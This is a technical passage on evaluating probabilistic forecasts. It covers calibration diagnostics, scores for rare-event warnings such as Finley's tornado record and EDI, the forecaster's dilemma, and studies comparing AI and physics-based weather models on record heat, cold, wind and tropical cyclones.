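Rank histograms take the same shapes. A U shape usually means overconfidence, but observation errors can also cause it by pushing observed values outside an ensemble that represents only the true weather. A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. Always forecasting the long-run distribution also produces a flat histogram if the climate is stable, and opposite faults can partly cancel. If a forecaster's distributions were half as wide as they should be in winter and twice as wide in summer, the outer tenths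 would each hold about 13% of observations instead of 10%, which looks like a mild fault.

The spread–skill ratio condenses the question of width into one number. It compares the typical spread of the ensemble with the typical error of its mean. If the members and the observation all have variance σ² around the same center, the mean of m members misses the observation with a variance of σ²(1 + 1/m). The ratio

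√((m + 1)/m) × (root mean square spread) / (root mean square error of the ensemble mean)

should therefore be close to 1. The correction factor is 1.15 for three members but only 1.01 for fifty. A value below 1 suggests that the ensemble is too narrow, though a constant bias also lowers the ratio by adding to the error. Verifiers can tell the two apart by checking whether the rank histogram slopes.

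### Choosing the groups

If every forecast is a different number, someone has to choose the boundaries between groups. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows how much this choice can matter, using daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. Dividing the same forecasts into 9, 10 or 11 equal intervals produced very different diagrams. With ten intervals, the curve had a sharp spike near 25%, which the paper attributes to too few cases in that group.

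Their remedy, called CORP, uses isotonic regression to choose the groups from the data, so that a higher forecast never has a lower estimated frequency. The algorithm sorts the outcomes by forecast, and wherever the frequency would fall from one group to the next, it merges the two groups and averages their outcomes. An example with eight forecasts shows how this works.

| Forecast | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
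|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happened | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Estimated frequency | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

At Niamey, the method showed that the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts overestimated the probability of rain. When the forecast probability was between 17% and 38%, it rained on 12.5% of days. When it was between 40% and 81%, it rained on 48% of days.

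CORP also yields a split like Murphy's that works for any proper score and stays exact when every forecast is different. Miscalibration is the score of the original forecasts minus the score after replacing them with the estimated frequencies (the recalibrated score). Discrimination is the score of a constant forecast of the overall frequency minus the recalibrated score. In the eight-forecast example, the Brier score is 0.20 for the original forecasts, 0.146 for the recalibrated ones and 0.25 for the constant forecast, so miscalibration is 0.054 and discrimination is 0.104. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the approach to forecasts of means and quantiles, so the approach could also test an adviser whose projections are single numbers.

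### How far a perfect forecaster strays by chance

Eight forecasts are too few to show that events forecast at 80% always happen. To judge how much of a departure from the diagonal is due to chance, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw consistency bands. They assume the stated probabilities are correct, simulate outcomes from them, redraw the diagram, and repeat this many times. The band covers the middle 90% of the simulated curves at each point. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), recommends consistency bands as the default because they show directly whether chance could explain the gap. The alternative is confidence bands, which surround the estimated curve instead of the diagonal.

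A simple calculation gives an idea of their width. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster uses ten probabilities (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%) equally often, and each one forms its own group. The binomial distribution then gives these 90% ranges for the observed frequency:

| Stated probability | 30 forecasts | 300 forecasts | 3,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–33% | 0–13% | 3–7% |
| 25% | 0–67% | 13–40% | 21–29% |
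| 45% | 0–100% | 30–60% | 40–50% |

If 30 forecasts are split into ten groups of three, almost any diagram is compatible with perfect calibration. Even with 300 forecasts, an overconfident forecaster who says 20% when the frequency is 30% would be hard to distinguish from a calibrated one at any single point. Merging groups narrows the range of results to expect from a calibrated forecaster. If all 30 forecasts were 30%, for example, a calibrated forecaster would usually see between 5 and 13 events, or 17% to 43%. But the diagram then shows only whether forecasts are too high or too low on average.

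Noise also inflates summary measures of calibration error, because they count distance from the diagonal as positive in either direction, so chance gaps don't cancel out. Machine learning papers commonly use the expected calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. For the perfect forecaster in the table, it would average about 0.19 with 30 forecasts, 0.06 with 300 and 0.02 with 3,000. A published calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of forecasts and how they were grouped.

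All these ranges assume independent outcomes. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) studied prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Allowing for contracts that depended on the same event made the standard errors of its calibration estimates roughly 50 times larger. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, this is like dividing the sample size by about 2,500.

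### Correcting forecasts from past errors

Once a forecaster has a long enough record, someone can use it to correct new forecasts. This is recalibration. Isotonic regression can supply the correction, and so can Platt scaling, which adjusts the log odds with two numbers estimated from the past:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a ln(p / (1 − p)) + b.

For the forecaster who says 20% and 80% when the events happen 30% and 70% of the time, a is 0.61 and b is 0. A new forecast of 80% becomes 70%, and one of 95% would become 86%, although there are no past forecasts of 95% to check this against. The correction lowers the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.21 by removing the reliability term. Resolution stays at 0.04, because changing the probability given to each group doesn't separate likely events from unlikely ones any better.

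Recalibration has had mixed results for language-model forecasters. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that recalibration learned from past forecasts can work better than training a model specifically to forecast. But in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) tested Platt scaling on questions from ForecastBench, a continually updated forecasting test, and found no clear overall gain for his main model. He had seen small gains with another model, mostly on questions where it wasn't shown a market price or base rate to start from.

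Recalibration has to wait for outcomes, and an evaluation that ignores the wait will overstate the benefit. In some of the tests in *Enhancing Medium-range Global Weather Forecasting with Spherical Harmonic Test-Time Calibration*, Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2026) use a past error in the correction only after the day being forecast has ended and any reporting delay has passed. For forecasts issued at midnight at the start of 1 May, the error for 2 May becomes usable on 3 May, and the error for 8 May on 9 May. They correct maps of single values such as temperature and don't test recalibrated probabilities, but the timing problem is the same.

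Their method fits a correction to as many as 64 past forecasts. Before applying it, the method fits a trial version to the older three quarters of those forecasts and checks whether it would have improved the latest quarter. Under the strict rule, on 238 start dates in 2018, the method reduced the error of GraphCast by 1.19% and that of Pangu-Weather, another machine-learned weather model, by 1.75%. The paper's main figure, an average reduction of 4.2% across 11 models, comes from a test that covered more variables and used errors once the forecast day had begun, before its average was known. One model's 20% improvement also raised that average, and the median was 1.34%.

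Correcting forecasts with past errors can make them worse, even when those errors are known in time. Simply adding the average recent error at each location made GraphCast 0.68% worse. The new method worsened about 26% of GraphCast's forecasts without the check on recent forecasts, and 0.3% with it. The check also reduced the average improvement, because it often blocked the correction altogether.

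GraphCast's gains persisted when Zhou and colleagues increased the delay by up to five days. That is encouraging for weather services, but five days is short compared with the seasons and model upgrades that change a weather model's errors. The method also needs at least 24 past errors. An adviser that issued one ten-year forecast a year would have its first usable error after ten years and its 24th after 33. Issuing more forecasts each year would supply more errors, but the first would still take ten years.

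### How well calibrated are language models?

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested language models on live prediction-market questions. By October 2025 they had 72,136 settled yes-or-no questions from 1,367 events. They report small calibration errors for many models, though market prices were still better calibrated, according to the summary of their results in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*. The number of questions overstates the evidence because there were about 53 per event, such as one for each team that might win a championship.

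Few studies separate calibration by lead time. The most relevant, *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compares two ways of turning the same evidence into a forecast. In the usual method, a language model reads all the evidence at once and gives an answer. In the paper's method, the model judges each item separately, and a fixed formula combines the judgments with a starting estimate. Across all lead times, the expected calibration error was 0.184 for the usual method and 0.088 for the new method. These figures compare the model's confidence in its preferred answer with how often that answer was right.

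Chen and colleagues then split the questions into lead times of 7, 30 and 60 days. The difference in overconfidence between the methods grew from 13.3 percentage points at 7 days to 23.3 at 60. They explain that the usual method kept giving one answer a high probability as the evidence became less direct, while theirs gave less extreme probabilities. The result suggests that overconfidence can grow with lead time, but a difference between two methods doesn't show how much each one changed. The longest lead time tested was also only 60 days, far shorter than ten years.

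*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models at five points in the life of 150 prediction markets, which had a median duration of 89 days. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier skill of +0.17 relative to the market price just after opening and −0.83 just before closing. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous finding, because the market price becomes more accurate as traders learn more, so a model's skill can fall even while its own forecasts improve. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and all the models it tested now have newer versions.

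Even market prices aren't equally well calibrated at all lead times. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that calibration in sports markets departed sharply from the ideal as the deadline approached, in all three leagues it examined. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found large differences in calibration between topics and advises researchers to separate results by topic and time horizon. A single reliability diagram for a language model can hide similar variation, because overconfidence on one type of question can offset underconfidence on another.

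### From quick questions to slow ones

A good record on questions that settle within weeks is some evidence that a system handles probabilities sensibly, but it may not carry over to longer-range questions, partly because small errors compound. Suppose a pump has a 0.5% chance of failing each month, independently of other months, and a forecaster says 1%. Even thousands of monthly forecasts might not reveal this error. Over ten years, though, the true chance of at least one failure is 45%, while the forecaster's monthly estimate, compounded correctly, gives 70%.

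Slow questions also leave more time for trends to change. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models simulated epidemics and real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation. Growth in these series can accelerate and then suddenly change course, and more capable models made worse forecasts. The problem appeared when the researchers included the upper tail in the scoring, but not when they scored the same answers on a single conventional threshold. An ordinary reliability diagram for one threshold could therefore miss it, so it helps to check tail calibration separately. The finding concerns this particular kind of series, but many long-range questions about disease, prices or technology involve such series.

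Scoring only the first slow questions to settle can also mislead evaluators. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of 100 independent questions of the form "Will this happen within ten years?" If the events are spread evenly over the decade, about six will have happened after two years. Only those six questions will have settled, because a "no" takes the full ten years. Events forecast at 30% will therefore seem to happen 100% of the time. Evaluators can avoid this by asking for a separate forecast for each deadline. The two-year forecasts should be about 6%, and all of them can be checked after two years.

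## Scoring forecasts of rare and extreme events

Meteorologists have argued about how to score forecasts of rare events since 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast of no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

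Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Critics soon pointed out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never forecast a tornado. Scoring by the percentage of correct forecasts therefore ranks someone who never gives a warning above someone who anticipated more than half of the tornadoes.

### Scores for warnings

Verifiers have since devised many other scores for yes-or-no warnings. In the formulas below, a is the number of hits (28), b the number of false alarms (72), c the number of misses (23) and d the number of correct forecasts of no tornado (2,680).

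| Score | Formula | Finley | Never forecasting a tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Hit rate | a / (a + c) | 55% | 0% |
| False alarm ratio | b / (a + b) | 72% | undefined |
| Critical success index | a / (a + b + c) | 0.23 | 0 |
| Peirce skill score | a / (a + c) − b / (b + d) | 0.52 | 0 |

The hit rate is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, and the false alarm ratio is the share of his warnings that were not followed by a tornado. A forecaster can easily improve one while worsening the other by warning more or less often. The critical success index counts both misses and false alarms but leaves out the correct forecasts of no tornado, most of which were easy. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed the last score in response to Finley's results. It is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is the share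 of tornado-free cases that had a warning (2.6% here). A forecaster who always warns or never warns gets zero.

These scores favor different warning policies. A forecaster who knows the chance of a tornado and wants to be right as often as possible should warn only when that chance is above 50%. Under the Peirce score, a hit adds 1/51 and a false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so warning raises the expected score whenever the chance is above 1.8%. Under the critical success index, a forecaster who scores as well as Finley did should warn when the chance is above about 19%. None of these thresholds necessarily suits the people who receive the warnings.

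### Why most scores shrink as events become rarer

Rarer events are usually harder to forecast, so their hit rates are lower. For example, if a system warns exactly as often as an event occurs, its hit rate might fall by 44% with each tenfold drop in the event's frequency. As events become rarer, many scores therefore approach zero even for a system that does far better than chance.

| Frequency of the event | Hit rate | Critical success index | Peirce skill score | EDI |
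|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 32% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

In the bottom row, the system catches 10% of events, 1,000 times as many as random warnings issued equally often would catch, yet its Peirce score is only 0.10.

The last column shows the extremal dependence index (EDI), which the statisticians Christopher Ferro and David Stephenson proposed in 2011 to avoid this problem. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate,

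EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H).

The EDI measures how fast the hit rate falls relative to the event's frequency as the event becomes rarer. If the frequency is s and the hit rate is s to the power δ, a system that warns as often as the event occurs has a false alarm rate close to s. Because the EDI is calculated from the logarithms of these two rates, it approaches (1 − δ)/(1 + δ). In the table δ is 0.25, so the limit is 0.6. For random warnings δ is 1 and the limit is zero.

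The symmetric version, SEDI, also uses the logarithms of 1 − F and 1 − H:

SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] / [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)].

The symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI) stays the same if a verifier swaps the labels "tornado" and "no tornado," but the extremal dependence index (EDI) can change. Finley's tornado forecasts have an EDI of 0.72 and a SEDI of 0.75.

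Both indices approach their maximum of 1 as the false alarm rate falls to zero, however many events the forecaster misses. An adviser whose only warning in a decade was correct, but who missed nine other disasters, would get a perfect score, so verifiers should also report how often a system warns. The indices also don't remove sampling error. Finley made 2,803 forecasts, but his hit rate depends on only 51 tornadoes. Even if those were independent, the 95% confidence interval for his underlying hit rate would run from about 41% to 69%.

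### How many cases a small probability needs

Suppose an adviser says that a type of event has a 1% chance in each case, and the true chance is 2%. An evaluator wants at most a 5% risk of rejecting the 1% figure if it is correct, and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the truth is 2%. With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.02, the usual approximation for the number of independent cases is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

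The numerator is 0.164 + 0.118 = 0.282. Dividing by 0.01 gives 28.2, and squaring that gives about 800 cases. In 800 cases, the evaluator would expect 8 events if the adviser's 1% forecast is right and 16 if the true chance is 2%. Telling a 0.1% chance from a 0.2% chance takes about 8,000 cases.

Collecting 800 cases of annual risk would take 800 years at a single reservoir, or eight years across 100 independent reservoirs. But if droughts cause a correlation of 0.1 between the reservoirs' outcomes in each year, the 100 reservoirs provide only about as much information as nine independent ones, and collecting the equivalent of 800 independent cases takes nearly 90 years. Smaller samples can still expose gross errors. If an adviser puts the risk at 1% and 10 of the first 50 independent cases go wrong, those 50 are enough to show that the estimate is too low.

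### Judging forecasters only on disasters

People often check forecasts only after something has gone wrong. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, leading someone to ask whether the forecast had predicted such high demand. In a more serious case, Italian prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial for failing to warn the public before an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009. A court sentenced all seven to prison in 2012. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

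*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this way of judging forecasts rewards exaggeration, so forecasters have to choose between honest forecasts and forecasts that will look good after a disaster. The paper uses a simulation to compare three forecasters of a quantity with a long-run mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first knew everything about each case that could be known in advance, the second knew only the long-run distribution, and the third, an "extremist", shifted the first forecaster's distribution up by 2.5.

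| Forecaster | CRPS in all cases | CRPS in the highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist forecaster did by far the worst over all cases but came first on the extreme outcomes alone. These rankings used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is a proper score, so a proper score doesn't help if the evaluator selects cases by their outcomes. If only outcomes above a threshold count, a forecaster does best by predicting with certainty that the outcome will exceed it.

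Selecting cases by their outcome also makes good forecasters look biased. In this simulation, the best forecasts possible with the available information averaged 0.67 when the outcome was 2, a shortfall of 1.33, and they averaged 1 when the outcome was 3, a shortfall of 2. They fell short because extreme outcomes are partly luck, which a forecast can't anticipate.

When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes highly predictable, the extremist no longer scored best. The dilemma is therefore most serious where forecasts are weakest, which probably includes advice about events ten years away. Evaluators can avoid the problem by grouping cases by forecast. For example, they can take every case in which an adviser gave at least a 20% chance of disaster and count how many disasters followed. They should not start from a list of disasters and ask who predicted them.

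### Weighting the tail

Evaluators who care mainly about extremes can use a score that emphasizes them without discarding the other cases. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up squared errors in the forecast probabilities, as CRPS does, but only for values above a threshold t:

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The evaluator chooses the threshold t before seeing the outcomes. An equivalent method is to replace every forecast and observed value below t with t, then calculate the ordinary continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

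Suppose the threshold is 40°C and a three-member ensemble predicts 38, 41 and 42°C. Replacing any value below the threshold with 40°C changes the forecasts to 40, 41 and 42°C. If all three members were below 40°C, all three forecasts would become 40°C.

| Observed temperature | Ensemble with 38, 41 and 42°C | Ensemble entirely below 40°C |
|---|---|---|
| 43°C | 1.56 | 3.00 |
| 35°C | 0.56 | 0 |

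The ensemble that gave a warning scores better if the heat arrives and worse if it doesn't. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist scored 0.575 on this measure, compared with 0.018 for the best possible forecaster.

The forecaster who knew only the long-run distribution scored 0.019, almost the best possible score. Weighting focuses a comparison on the tail but adds no information about it. Lerch and colleagues also tested how often each score could distinguish the correct distribution from a heavier-tailed alternative when only about five observations were expected beyond the threshold. For extreme thresholds, the ordinary log score did so much more often than the weighted scores. The weighted CRPS also ignores differences between forecasts below the threshold, so it makes sense to report an unweighted score with it.

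A forecaster with a good tail score may still give extreme events the wrong probabilities. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) therefore check tail calibration, which has two conditions. One is that extremes should happen as often as forecast. If the daily probabilities of exceeding 40°C add up to 10 over many days, the temperature should exceed 40°C on about 10 of them. The ratio of observed to expected events, called the occurrence ratio, should be close to 1.

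The other condition concerns how severe the extremes are. Suppose the forecasts give a 10% chance of exceeding 40°C and a 2% chance of exceeding 42°C. Of the days that exceed 40°C, about a fifth should then exceed 42°C. More generally, if F is the forecast distribution,

Fₜ(y) = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

gives the forecast probability of staying at or below y once the threshold t has been passed. Over the cases that exceed t, the values of Fₜ at the observed temperatures should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, like the PIT values of any calibrated forecast. Evaluators need both checks, because a forecaster could describe the severity of heat waves correctly while predicting far too many of them.

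### A verdict against AI on record weather

These choices matter a lot when testing whether AI models can forecast record-breaking weather. Developers usually train the models on data from 1979 onward, and machine-learning models often do badly outside the range of their training data.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* in April 2026, after a 2025 preprint titled *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They used ERA5 to find the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind for each land grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, 162,751 values broke the heat records, 32,991 the cold records and 53,345 the wind records. A single heat wave could produce many record-breaking values, because they counted each grid cell separately every 12 hours.

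Zhang and colleagues compared HRES, the European Centre's most detailed single forecast, with three AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. All four predict one value for each place and time, without probabilities. Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors at nearly all lead times. But when the root mean square error was calculated only for record-breaking cases, HRES did better on heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

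The AI models also forecast too few records, and their forecasts fell further short of the observed value the more it exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models act as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. They expected AI ensembles to have similar difficulties, because developers train them on the same historical data.

Zhang and colleagues recognized the forecaster's dilemma and ran further checks. At a given rate of false alarms, HRES correctly forecast more records than the AI models did. HRES also had smaller errors when they selected cases in which both it and an operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. Their conclusion therefore doesn't depend solely on selecting cases by outcome.

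### The opposite result with ensembles

In October 2026, Wessel and colleagues published their comparison of two operational AI ensembles from Google: WeatherGen, a version of the GenCast model, and WeatherNext 2. They compared these mainly with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. They also included a version of that ensemble with a statistical correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, because weather services usually correct raw output before issuing it.

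| | Zhang and colleagues | Wessel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Single values | Ensembles of 50 to 64 members |
| Test years | 2018 and 2020 | 2022 |
| Records | Heat, cold and wind | Heat |
| Cases in the main test | Only those in which a record fell | All cases |
| Main scores | Root mean square error | Brier score and threshold-weighted CRPS |
| Observations in the main test | ERA5 for AI models, the European Centre's operational analysis for HRES | Operational analysis for all systems |
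| Better on records | Physics-based model | AI models |

Both studies took their record thresholds from 1979 to 2017, but Wessel and colleagues scored all forecasts, whether or not the temperature exceeded the threshold. The AI ensembles had better Brier scores for records at all lead times tested, from 12 hours to five days. The table below shows Brier skill three days ahead, relative to the raw physics-based ensemble, and how often the observed record was hotter than every ensemble member, across all lead times.

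| Ensemble | Brier skill for records | Records above every member | Occurrence ratio for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 0% | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

In about four out of ten records, no member of the raw physics-based ensemble was as hot as the observed temperature. For the AI ensembles, this happened in one or two out of ten.

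That comparison counts only cases in which a record fell, so an ensemble could do well by predicting too much heat. The corrected physics-based ensemble partly did this. Its share of missed records was as low as the AI models', but it forecast about 39% more records than occurred (an occurrence ratio of 0.72). The AI ensembles missed few records without greatly overpredicting them, which is much better evidence that they can anticipate record heat.

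Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also studied 2022 and found a similar advantage for heat and cold. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one on a coarser grid, using ERA5 as the observations and records from 1979 to 2021. For heat records, the AI ensembles improved the threshold-weighted CRPS by 18% to 34% two days ahead and by 2% to 10% ten days ahead. For wind, three of the AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one at the record threshold, but the fourth did 29% worse at two days.

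The AI models' advantage on heat grew to between 55% and 62% for values at least two local standard deviations beyond the old record. This is weaker evidence against a soft cap than it appears, because much of the advantage comes from cases without such extreme heat. The physics-based ensemble forecast heat this extreme about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI models gained by avoiding false alarms. Only 28 combinations of grid cell and time reached that level, and on those, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physics-based one. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is weak evidence that a system will recognize a disaster.

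When cold that far beyond the record occurred, the AI ensembles forecast it better than the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted CRPS on those cases was 0.38°C, compared with 0.74°C for the physics-based ensemble.

### Why the conclusions differ

The studies' results differ partly because they tested different types of forecast. The AI models in the earlier study gave single values, which tend toward the average of the possible outcomes. When a record has a 20% chance of being broken, that average will usually be below the record. An ensemble can show the same risk by putting a fifth of its members above the record.

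Selecting cases by outcome also makes any imperfectly informed forecast look too mild, and the effect grows with the margin by which a record is broken. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore argue that underprediction that grows with this margin doesn't prove that a model has a cap.

But these points don't fully explain why HRES fell short by less than the AI models did, because realistic variability alone doesn't remove the shortfall. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, forecasts drawn at random from the best possible distribution, instead of set to its mean, would also average only 1 when the outcome was 3.

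Wessel and colleagues report that HRES was above the mean of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of record cases. They attribute this to HRES being a single physical simulation, which doesn't shrink toward the mean. But if HRES were like another ensemble member, it should have been above the mean about half the time, so it must have differed systematically from the ensemble. This may be because it used a finer grid in 2022, or because the observations in this test came from its own starting conditions.

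Another test measures how much information a forecast contains, separately from how accurate its stated values are. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* applied such a test, the potential CRPS, to the same models' forecasts for 2020. It converts single-value forecasts to probabilities before scoring them. When the score gave extra weight to record values and used ERA5 as the observations for all models, GraphCast did better than HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time.

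The paper also reports a parallel test on 2022 data, in which all models started from the operational analysis and were scored against it. HRES had smaller errors on observed records in this test. It also had the best weighted potential CRPS at short lead times, but not consistently at longer ones. Most of the AI models' errors were missed records, while most of HRES's were false alarms. Together, the results suggest that someone who reads a temperature from GraphCast as the expected maximum may well be underprepared for a record, even though the forecast contains useful information about the risk.

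The ranking of models can also depend on which dataset is used as the observations. By Wessel and colleagues' definition, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. With ERA5 as the observations, the physics-based ensemble beat both operational AI ensembles on the Brier score for records three days ahead, but results at other times of day favored the AI models. Van Velthoven and colleagues reexamined the single-value forecasts for 2020 and found that the ranking on heat and cold records could reverse when only the observations changed. HRES still had smaller errors on observed wind records with either dataset, so the earlier finding is better supported for wind than for temperature.

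Measurements from weather stations offer a more independent check, although both analyses use them too. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations and found that the AI ensembles still did better than the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. But 50% to 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, and 62% to 63% were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, partly because a forecast for a grid cell can't capture every local peak.

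### What one year of heat records leaves open

The comparison by Wessel and colleagues contains hundreds of thousands of records, but they all come from 2022 and many belong to the same heat waves. The researchers resampled blocks of five days, so the confidence intervals allow for some of this, but they can't show how the models would have done in a year with different ocean temperatures or heat waves. The results also varied by region. WeatherGen's Brier skill for records was only 1% to 2% in Australia and in the middle and high latitudes of the Southern Hemisphere.

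Temperature is also one of the easier quantities to study, because it changes smoothly from place to place and one hot spell supplies many cases. Heavy rain can be much more local. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) checked 32 months of US rainfall forecasts, made up to two days ahead, against rain gauge observations. It treated the forecast values around each gauge as an ensemble, so a model could get partial credit for rain in slightly the wrong place. When the areas used for the two models were similar in size, a detailed physics-based model beat a version of GraphCast on extreme rain only at short lead times. Neither model was better overall, and the study did not test forecasts more than two days ahead.

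### Tropical cyclones: better tracks, weak winds

A tropical cyclone forecast can put the storm in the right place and still badly underestimate its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones that had reached sustained winds of at least 64 knots (33 m/s), 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025.

The researchers scored the tracks by turning each ensemble's predicted positions into a map of probability density and taking the logarithm of the density at the storm's observed position. This method scores the whole ensemble rather than its average position, which may lie on a path that no member predicts.

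FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, had a better track score than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of storms in 2025, and an operational version of GenCast did for 78%. The shares were lower for storms from 2021 to 2023, at 68% for another version of GenCast and 58% for Nvidia's FourCastNet 3. The systems and storms differed between the two periods, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement.

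These percentages leave out storms that too few ensemble members reproduced, so they cover only 41 of the 53 storms in 2025. The omission doesn't seem to have created the AI models' advantage, because those models also detected storms more often. On average, the observed storm appeared in 79% of FGN's members and 78% of GenCast's, compared with 66% of the physics-based ensemble's.

The AI models, FGN and GenCast, did worse on storm intensity, which was their main problem. In 2025, both underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times compared with the operational analysis, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. But they located the areas of strongest wind better and kept a realistic relationship between wind and pressure.

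The training data may be partly responsible. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the storms from FGN and GenCast resembled those in ERA5, even though developers had further trained both models on the operational analysis. Selecting strong storms also makes unbiased forecasts look too weak. But the physics-based ensemble was subject to the same selection and had a smaller bias, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

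Chalumeau and colleagues studied known cyclones, so their results can't show how often the AI models would raise false alarms by predicting storms that never appear. They note that checking the probability of a cyclone would require cases in which none formed. The results support using the models to help predict where an existing or developing storm will go, but give less reason to trust their forecasts of peak winds.

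### Warnings about events that have never happened

Suppose the water authority has 43 years of records, the reservoir has never fallen below its intake pipes, and an AI adviser gives a 2% chance that it will do so next year. The past frequency is zero, which is a poor reference forecast because a single occurrence would give it an infinite log score. If years are independent and conditions are stable, next year is as likely as any of the 43 recorded years to have the lowest water level, so the chance of a new record low is 1 in 44, or 2.3%. Falling below the pipes would require a record low, so the reference forecast should be at most 2.3%. A forecast much higher than that would need evidence that something has changed, such as rising demand or a drier climate.

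But the record doesn't rule out a higher risk. Even if the true chance were 6.7% a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no such event in 43 years. So 43 years without an event is only weak evidence against an adviser who says 2%, and it doesn't show that the adviser can tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk.

The results on record weather are relevant, but a temperature that breaks a record in London could be ordinary in Madrid, and a model trained on the whole world may have learned from many similar cases. Zhang and colleagues cite GraphCast's good forecast of the unprecedented 2024 rainfall in Dubai as a possible example of this. Local records therefore don't measure how well a model would forecast an event with no close parallel anywhere, which is a much harder test.

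Forecasting an unusual event a few days ahead also differs from estimating how often it will occur over many years. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin and colleagues (2025) trained an AI emulator on 100 years of weather from a simplified climate model and used it to estimate how often week-long heat waves would occur over France and the US Midwest. They checked the estimates against 50,000 summers simulated with the original model. The emulator alone got the frequencies wrong even for heat waves that should occur about once a decade.

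The emulator was still useful for short-term forecasts. In another experiment, the researchers ran 400 copies of the physics-based model. They regularly used the emulator to predict which copies were heading toward a heat wave, then duplicated those and dropped some of the others. They kept track of these changes so they could calculate the original probabilities. This produced accurate frequencies for events as rare as once in 50,000 years. The same emulator could therefore identify developing heat waves but not estimate how often they should occur. The test used only a simplified model with a stable climate, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for the real atmosphere.

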